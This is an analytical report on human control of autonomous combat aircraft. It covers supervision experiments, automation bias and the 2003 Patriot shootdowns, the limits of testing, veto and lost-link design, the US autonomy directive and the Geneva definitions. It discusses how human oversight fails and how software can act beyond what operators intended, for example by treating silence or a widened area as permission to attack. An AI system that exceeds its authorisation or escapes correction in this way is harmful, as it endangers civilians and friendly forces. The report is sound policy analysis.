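One person can supervise many more machines by commanding them in groups instead of attending to each one. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied a commander in DARPA field exercises who was often overloaded but still completed missions. IEEE Spectrum reported that the overload came most often from devising several new tactics or checking which vehicles were available to launch. The number of robots seemed to matter less than earlier theories had suggested. The number of decisions that adaptive aircraft pass back to a person may therefore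 be a better guide to that person's workload than the size of the group.

In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) tested how well 40 military aircrew members judged target proposals from imaginary drones. The aircrew received ten proposals while flying low over terrain for 15 minutes in a virtual-reality cockpit. Each proposal included a picture and a statement about where the target was relative to a reference point. They had ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct, and half the statements were false.

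At first, the two groups in the experiment made errors 48 and 51 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. One group then practised the task on an ordinary computer for 45 minutes. A day later, its error rate was 25 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the untrained group. Its members also answered faster, in 6.0 seconds on average instead of 7.5.

The test involved only one awkward spatial judgement, and a real drone would presumably be wrong less than half the time. A better display might also help more than training. Even so, the first result is a reason for caution about human approval. If people accept or reject proposals at random, requiring their consent stops half of the good attacks as well as half of the bad ones.

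*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) tested a situation closer to the planned use of CCA. In an F-16 simulator, 28 people, half of them military pilots, directed four CCA against air defences. A tablet combined the drones' sensor data into a score that indicated whether each of five contacts was a real target or a decoy. Participants could also check each drone's data separately. They identified contacts less accurately in missions where the tablet's recommendations were bad overall.

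Early recommendations had a lasting effect on trust. When the first three recommendations in a mission were good and the last two bad, trust stayed close to the level it reached when all five were good. When the first three were bad, trust stayed low even though the last two were good. This pattern appeared even though participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, which pilots in combat often would not. The result suggests that a pilot may keep following an aircraft's advice after an enemy starts to deceive its sensors. Scielzo and Lin work for CAE, a company that sells military simulators and training, but this result does not make teamwork look easy.

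Better cockpit design can reduce the problem. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, had pilots carry out other tasks during live combat manoeuvres while software appeared to be flying. A system that helped the pilots divide their attention improved their performance, reduced their mental workload and raised their trust in the software, though higher trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable.

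### Lost awareness and the Patriot shootdowns

The U.S. Air Force report describes how people supervising automation fall "out of the loop", which means they are slow to notice a problem and then slow to understand it. Their attention can decline after as little as 30 minutes of monitoring. People also find it easier to stay aware when software gathers information or carries out tasks than when it generates options or picks the best one. An aircraft that performs a mission needs software to generate options and choose among them, and this makes the aircraft harder to supervise.

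Human control is also harder when operators trust the system too much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how people favour a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. Instructive military cases involve the Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is a ground-based system and does not replan missions, but its crews had to supervise software that classified targets faster than they could investigate them.

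The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The Tornado did not reply to an electronic identification signal, probably because its identification equipment had lost power without warning the crew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

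The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They also lacked independent information about the wider airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they had only a radio relay through a nearby battery. The inquiry thought more information would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

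The second shootdown resulted from an attempt to add human control. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Radar interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile but did find a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor shot it down, killing the pilot.

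The officer gave an order without realising what the machine would do with it. The US Air Force report recommends having as few modes as possible and making the current one obvious, which addresses this kind of mistake. An adaptive aircraft could surprise an operator in a similar way if the operator widened its permitted area to give it room to manoeuvre and the software treated the change as permission to attack targets there.

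US Patriot units made 11 engagements in that campaign, so the two friendly aircraft accounted for 18 per cent. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army study of human factors, traces the cause to choices made years earlier, when designers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew without checking whether people could do those tasks well. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over engagements and training them with confusing scenarios and surprises.

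Investigators had trouble assigning responsibility. The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, from the missile's classification rules to the route that planners had chosen for returning aircraft. The American inquiry into the loss of the F/A-18 recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. With an adaptive aircraft, responsibility could be divided further among the people who set its limits, built its threat models, tested it and monitored it in flight.

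### Why testing an adaptive aircraft is harder

Testing could give future supervisors better grounds for trusting an adaptive aircraft, but it can only sample what the aircraft might do. According to the U.S. Air Force report, it is also difficult to find the boundaries where such software's behaviour changes. The aircraft's own choices also affect which situations it meets. If it flies north around one radar, it may come within range of another that the tests did not include.

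A large number of successful trials shows less than people may expect. Suppose each trial has the same chance p of failure, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the usual 95 per cent upper bound on p, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

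p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, 500 aircraft flying one mission each would have five failures on average. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If 290 of the 300 flights took place with a clear radio signal and ten under jamming, the failure rate under jamming could be as high as 26 per cent, because only those ten flights tested it. Repeating the same flight against the same radar 300 times is worse still, because the trials are not independent tests of how the software handles different conditions.

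Simulation can cheaply supply enough test runs to bound the failure rate, but that bound applies only to failures in the simulator. An enemy will also look for conditions that testers missed. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of later Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the test script.

If the software keeps learning, aircraft that fly different missions may start to behave differently from one another. Freezing the software before deployment avoids this but leaves it unable to learn from new conditions. Run-time assurance reduces the testing needed to show that an aircraft stays within its flight limits, but not the testing needed for its choice of target.

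### Short vetoes and limits set in advance

Some critics argue that a person who has only seconds to use a veto has control in name only. Hawley writes that the Army's requirement for "positive human control" over air defence could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Breaking Defense (2017) quotes a similar view, that a complacent or inattentive supervisor gives only "the illusion of human judgment".

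An operator who is busy with one jet may not have time to veto an attack by another. In an invented example, a jet gives its operator ten seconds to veto an attack, and the operator needs seven seconds to judge it, about as long as the aircrew in Hurault and colleagues' study took to answer a much simpler question. If the message arrives during a 20-second task for another jet, the operator must finish that task within three seconds to answer in time. If the message is equally likely to arrive at any point in the task, the chance of this is 3/20, or 15 per cent. The other 85 per cent of the time, the attack goes ahead unless the operator drops the first task.

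A longer veto period helps, but the person may still have nothing to add. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but little information beyond what the same system had given them. Approval is most valuable when the person has enough time to decide and has information that the software lacks.

Defenders of more autonomous aircraft can reply that well-chosen limits give people more control than hurried approvals do. Commanders can spend hours setting limits, using maps, intelligence and legal advice. The limits apply to every action the software considers, including those that come up while the operator is busy. They also suit defending against attacks too large for people to handle one shot at a time. Hawley criticizes Patriot but accepts a high level of automation against a mass of incoming ballistic missiles.

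The Tornado case is evidence against careless limits as well as hurried approval. Patriot's classification rules were a kind of limit on target type, set in advance, but they were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The British inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's route followed published procedures that did not take the positions of the Patriot batteries into account. Having hours to prepare does not help commanders if they use the time to write generic rules.

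Limits are the stronger control when they depend on facts that planners can know beforehand and software can measure reliably, such as borders, times and the coordinates of an approved target. They are weaker when the software has to interpret sensor data or the situation may change after take-off. In those cases, a person's approval can add protection if few requests arrive at once and the display shows the evidence behind each one. A short period for vetoing an attack is the weakest of these controls, because the attack proceeds unless a person notices, understands and responds in time.

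### When the radio link fails

Losing the link affects each form of control differently:

| Control | With a working link | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The aircraft acts when a person agrees | It cannot get new approval |
| Veto | The aircraft acts unless a person objects | Nobody can object, so the result depends on what silence means to the software |
| Recall | A person can end the mission | Only a return condition set in advance can end it |
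| Limits | They apply, and people can change them | They still apply, but people cannot update them |
| Records | The aircraft can send them during the flight | It must store them, and may lose them if it crashes |

If the software waits ten seconds for a veto and then proceeds, it will treat silence caused by a jammed link as consent. A safer design would first check that the operator received the message, and treat silence as a refusal if it could not confirm this. When the link was jammed, the veto would then work like a requirement for approval, and the aircraft could no longer attack anything that people had not already authorised.

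The 2012 version of the US weapons directive, as quoted in the U.S. Air Force report, set a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft. If communications failed, the system was not to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under this rule, the mission-performing jet could still attack the fixed radar but not the truck.

Aircraft can keep cooperating without a link to their commander. *GURU* describes trials in DARPA's CODE programme in which one mission commander supervised several aircraft, including some trials with communications offline and no satellite navigation. While the link is down, fan-out no longer depends on how fast the commander works, and each aircraft's neglect time must be at least as long as the outage. A jet that can fly acceptably for 60 seconds without help would be in difficulty for the last nine minutes of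 a ten-minute outage, even if it were the commander's only aircraft.

Limits can go out of date while they remain in force. Friendly troops may move into the permitted area, or the commander may no longer want the target destroyed. An expiry time reduces this risk by withdrawing permission to attack unless a person renews it. If permission lasts only ten minutes, an enemy can stop the jet from attacking by jamming its communications for that long. Extending permission to three hours makes this harder, but the jet may then attack based on a decision made three hours earlier.

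## Weapons rules under revision in Washington and Geneva, 2023 to 2026

In the United States, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, governs whether the armed forces may have a jet that a commander can permit to attack for three hours without contact. Governments have also been discussing international rules in Geneva since 2014. Both sets of rules came up for revision in 2026.

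### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. But unless an exemption applies, the under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer, must approve each one before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition, fielding.

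The first review mostly concerns designs and plans, and the second concerns results:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows people to exercise it | Displays, training and tactics have worked in demonstrations |
| Failures | The design makes them unlikely and limits the damage | Protections are in place, and someone monitors for new causes of failure |
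| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon, and engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

Formal development of a major weapon begins only at a set point in the Pentagon's buying process, and "fielding" excludes tests and exercises. Engineers could therefore fly target-selecting software on a test range before any senior review.

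The 2023 text from the U.S. Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, or vehicles with people on board, from sudden or very large attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, which would seem to include a radar jammer

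The last three exemptions apply only when the target is equipment. The Phalanx gun on a crewed warship fits the second exemption when it shoots at incoming missiles. Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and a legal review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. A law for the 2026 fiscal year, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The public therefore cannot check how strictly officials apply the rules.

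An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. Officials could often have to decide whether this has happened with collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), because Shield AI expects to update the aircraft's software overnight between flights. The wording of each approval may matter as much as the directive, since an approval for "air-to-air missions over the sea" would cover many updates, while an approval for one version of the software against two types of target would cover few.

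### "Appropriate" human judgment

All these weapons, whether or not they need senior review, must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The phrase requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with due care and in accordance with the law of war, but they do not have to control it by hand or approve each shot.

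A commander could therefore meet the standard without approving each attack, for example by studying a stretch of sea, confirming that the only radars there belong to enemy warships, and letting a jet attack any of them for one hour.

To support this general standard, the directive requires displays that make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, training in what the software can and cannot do, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. However, it sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of aircraft per operator, although experiments on supervision suggest that both strongly affect whether human control works. Fixed limits would suit some weapons badly, so leaving the decision to reviewers is defensible. But the reviews are secret, so outsiders cannot tell what "appropriate" has come to mean in practice.

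### One jet with two modes

A hypothetical uncrewed jet has two modes. In order mode, it fires only at a target a pilot has picked, and only when the pilot gives the order. In area mode, the pilot assigns a block of airspace and the jet chooses which aircraft to attack there. Both modes use the same airframe, missiles and planning software.

If the jet has only order mode, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, although officials should document why. Adding area mode means it needs both reviews, even if commanders expect to use order mode on almost every flight. The directive explicitly covers weapons with both kinds of mode.

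The table applies the 2023 rules to versions of the jet that can accept only one kind of order:

| What the jet may do | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at one aircraft that the pilot picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack a particular group of four fighters that the pilot picked, in any sequence | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any fighter of a certain type in an area while the pilot can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
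| Do the same with nobody able to stop it | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shoot down missiles aimed at itself while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |

The last row could matter for CCA, whose work may include protecting themselves and the crewed fighters they accompany. An exemption probably covers software that shoots down a missile heading for an F-22. It is less clear whether the exemption covers an attack on the enemy fighter that launched the missile, because that fighter is equipment with a person inside.

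The rules also depend on how a weapon is intended to be used. Suppose the jet's software could choose targets, but the Air Force disables that function and trains its pilots only in order mode. The jet would arguably not need senior review, because nobody intends it to act autonomously in any mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a similar case, Anduril's Altius drones, which could plausibly carry out a whole attack themselves, although by the company's account an operator makes the final decision. The directive forbids commanders to modify or use an exempt weapon in a way that would need approval, but that rule may be easier to break than a physical limit.

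Losing the radio link does not by itself change the jet's category. The 2023 text has no equivalent of the 2012 rule on lost links, but its definitions lead to a similar result. If designers intend the jet to pick new targets whenever jamming cuts the link, the jet has an autonomous mode and needs senior review.

### When a selected group scatters

The boundary between the two modes can also shift during a flight. One example, from Just Security, is a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which would count under the directive as a target group that a person selected. When the swarm arrives twenty minutes later, the tanks have split up to hide. It is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one.

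A rough calculation shows the difficulty. If the tanks can drive at 30 kilometres per hour, each could be 10 kilometres from its original position, in any direction. The search area is then

π × 10² ≈ 314 square kilometres,

and some of the tanks in it may belong to other units. Aircraft scatter faster. Fighters flying at 250 metres per second can be 30 kilometres away in two minutes, which gives a search area of about 2,800 square kilometres.

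The directive defines target selection as identifying a target or group for engagement. This suggests that a jet is still attacking the aircraft the pilot picked as long as its sensors follow all four fighters without a break. If it loses them, searches again and decides that four new radar contacts are probably the same group, it would be identifying targets itself, and a jet in order mode should then ask the pilot again or stop. This matters especially for an aircraft that can replan, because it can continue a search that a jet with a fixed route would have to abandon.

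### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on artificial intelligence in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretary of defense, whom it calls the secretary of war, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive, and it required yearly reviews after that. The fixed schedule is itself a substantial change, because previous updates came at irregular intervals.

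The memorandum does not specify how the categories should change. It calls for agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and rigorously tested. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. If the new directive applied that definition literally, a jet that attacks under jamming would be hard to reconcile with it, because nobody could monitor or correct the jet until the link returned.

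As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no revised text appears to be public, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one. By law, the Pentagon must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, but the notice need not be public. The memorandum also called for a classified annex. The 2023 text is therefore still the latest public guide to American policy, but details such as the exemptions may be out of date.

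According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. A chapter on the future anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The two statements are compatible if the official was describing current systems and the chapter future ones. If weapons moved from human approval to human monitoring, many more would need senior review under the 2023 rules, which would increase the pressure to shorten reviews or widen the exemptions.

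A planned military command could affect who carries out the reviews. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command with some of the powers of a military service. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its planners aim to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of 2026 and begin operations by 1 October 2027. The 2023 directive makes the heads of the services, Special Operations Command and defence agencies responsible for testing weapons, arranging legal reviews and submitting weapons for approval. If the new command develops its own weapons, the directive will need to give it the same duties. Otherwise, when a weapon passes between organisations, it could be unclear which one must submit it for approval.

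### Proposals for the new text

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes a broader definition. It argues that the important decisions are moving from the drone to the software that commands it. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, combines data from drones, satellites and other sources, and helps units keep track of whose drone is where. CSIS expects programs of this kind eventually to choose both targets and weapons. Its definition would therefore cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without a person, whether the agent is inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere.

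Suppose a program on the ground assigns targets to four uncrewed jets, and no person checks the assignments. An official who examined only the jets would see aircraft that attack only their assigned targets. A careful reader of the 2023 directive should still classify the arrangement as autonomous, because a semi-autonomous weapon needs a target selected by an operator, and the directive defines an operator as a person (Sari, 2026). CSIS's proposed change would remove any doubt and bring the program under review, which makes sense if the program will command many different weapons.

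The definition could become too broad. CSIS also describes it as covering any agent in the military whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include a program that only merges radar tracks or schedules fuel deliveries. The narrower wording, which requires the software to select and engage targets, is better. CSIS wants the armed forces to experiment with autonomous systems sooner and does not propose the change as a way to restrain autonomy.

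Just Security recommends keeping the current categories and clarifying their boundaries. Under its proposal, the Pentagon would explain how narrowly a "specific target group" must be defined and how to classify AI that proposes plans to commanders. For a jet like the one with two modes, this would probably help most, because a pilot could know before take-off whether an order to pursue a scattered formation still counts as a semi-autonomous attack.

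The two publications also disagree about what is already in use. Just Security reports that Russia's V2U drone can apparently find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS calls the V2U "fully autonomous" but also says nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", which it describes as a machine that is given a goal and then plans its route, finds the target and chooses how to strike. That description resembles mission performance with the choice of target added. CSIS's proposed legal definition, however, refers only to selecting and engaging targets, not to planning a route.

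Gallego (2026), a US senator, was more concerned about the speed of the revision. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, he warned that weaker safeguards or compressed testing could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians. He added that enemies might provoke such accidents to make allies restrict American bases or flights over their territory. He asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent this and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their countries.

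This was a warning about what officials might do under pressure, since the memorandum did not order shorter tests. Statistics support the warning. Even if every trial succeeds, cutting the number of trials by two thirds roughly triples the highest failure rate that testers cannot rule out, though a slow review does not guarantee good tests either.

### The definition in the Geneva talks

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. An expert group has worked on lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. It decides by consensus, so a single country can block a text, and the wording of its definition has changed repeatedly:

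| Version | What the weapon does without a person | How its parts fit together |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Identifies "and/or" selects, and engages | An integrated combination |
| Chair's proposal, debated in September 2025 | Selects and engages | An integrated combination |
| December 2025 | Identifies, selects and engages | A functionally integrated combination |
| September 2026 | Is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging in a way that results in death | A combination "operating together" |

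The first version comes from the Congressional Research Service (2025) and the second from Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The latter, published by disarmament campaigners, describes the word "identify" as one of the most disputed points. Including the word can change which aircraft the definition covers. In Boeing's missile test, the crew of an F/A-18F identified the target for the MQ-28. If a future crew identified six enemy aircraft and the uncrewed jet chose which to attack, the jet would select and engage, but its owner could argue that the definition did not apply because a person had done the identifying. The American directive avoids this argument by defining selection as a form of identification.

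The December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), specified that a weapon can still be autonomous if a person sets the parameters of its targets, which closed another possible loophole. The Harpy, which searches for radar signals that people have specified in advance, would therefore have counted as autonomous.

The version adopted in September 2026 replaced "functionally integrated" with "operating together", which raised a new question about where a weapon ends. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two might well be operating together. In a network where different sensors find, check and pass on targets, the weapon could consist of different parts from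 one attack to the next. The group's chair said the two phrases had the same meaning, which Sari doubts.

CSIS wants to include the software that directs weapons, whereas the Geneva wording might unintentionally include that software and much else. Sari points out that a sensor that is not a weapon might therefore need the legal review that Article 36 of the Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol requires for new weapons, merely because the sensor could contribute to an autonomous attack.

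The Geneva definition also differs from American practice in using the word "capable." If the Air Force disabled area mode on the imaginary jet, it could argue that the jet had no autonomous mode under the directive. In Geneva, another government could reply that the jet was still capable of choosing its targets. In 2024, Britain raised a similar objection to definitions based on capability. The objection has some merit, but a definition based only on intention has the opposite weakness, because a government can quickly change its intentions.

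### The September text and the November conference

The expert group met in March 2026 and again from 31 August. Its last session was due to end on 4 September but ran into the early hours of the next day, when the group agreed on its report. Besides the definition, the report contains "elements of an instrument", which are non-binding building blocks for a possible agreement. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's condition for joining the consensus was that the elements create no new legal obligations.

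According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and other countries insisted on cuts. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or the design and development of weapons, and it refers only to the law of war rather than all international law.

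The loss of the wording on predictability and explainability matters especially for aircraft that change their own plans, because replanning makes both harder to achieve. The wording might have pushed governments to demand the detailed records that investigators would need after an accident. Individual governments can still demand those records, and the American directive already calls for technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain.

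At the convention's review conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Early on 21 November, the conference reached a compromise that, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

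Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations the month before. Both reactions are reasonable, since governments agreed for the first time to draft an instrument, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding one finished by the end of 2026. Because decisions require consensus, the number of supporters matters less than whether the few opponents change their minds by 2028.

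### Should the rules depend on replanning?

The American directive and the Geneva definition both classify weapons by the human role in choosing and attacking targets, not by whether an aircraft makes its own plan. They do so because the main duties in the law of war concern attacks. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. An unarmed jet that plans a new route for itself may break aviation rules, but it is not carrying out an attack.

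The December 2025 draft in Geneva came closest to regulating adaptation. It recommended that states ensure an autonomous weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without a human, including through machine learning during the mission. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records concern about the word "significantly" at consultations in January. "Mission parameters" is just as unclear. If the term covers only the goal, permitted targets, area and time limit, the mission-performing jet in the radar example could take its northern detour without approval. If it also covers waypoints, almost any detour might need a person's approval, and an aircraft without a radio link would have to fly on towards the truck's missiles or go home.

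A rule against replanning would be hard to enforce. A manufacturer could replace the planning program with thousands of stored routes and claim that the aircraft only follows instructions. The rule might also cause harm, for example by preventing a jet from avoiding a town on its original route.

However, even when the target stays the same, replanning can change the direction of an attack as well as its timing. Suppose a commander approves a missile attack on the fixed radar at 05:00, when the road beside it is empty, and from the west, so that a missile that overshoots would land in open fields. If the jet detours around the truck and arrives from the north, an overshooting missile would land in a village.

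The directive's requirement on time and area addresses part of this problem, but the direction of attack, the choice of weapon and the presence of civilians can matter as much. A better rule would let an aircraft change its route freely but end its permission to attack when a new plan departs from the assumptions behind that permission. In the example, the commander could approve an attack between 04:45 and 05:30 from any direction between south-west and north-west. The jet could then take a detour that brought it back to the west by 05:10 without new approval, but it would need new approval to approach from the north at any time.

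Such a rule would apply equally to a jet following a stored fallback route, so officials would not have to decide whether its software was planning. Commanders would have to record, in terms software can check, why they considered an attack acceptable. Some assumptions, such as that a road is empty, are hard for an aircraft to confirm, and a jammed jet would have to give up some attacks a person would have allowed.
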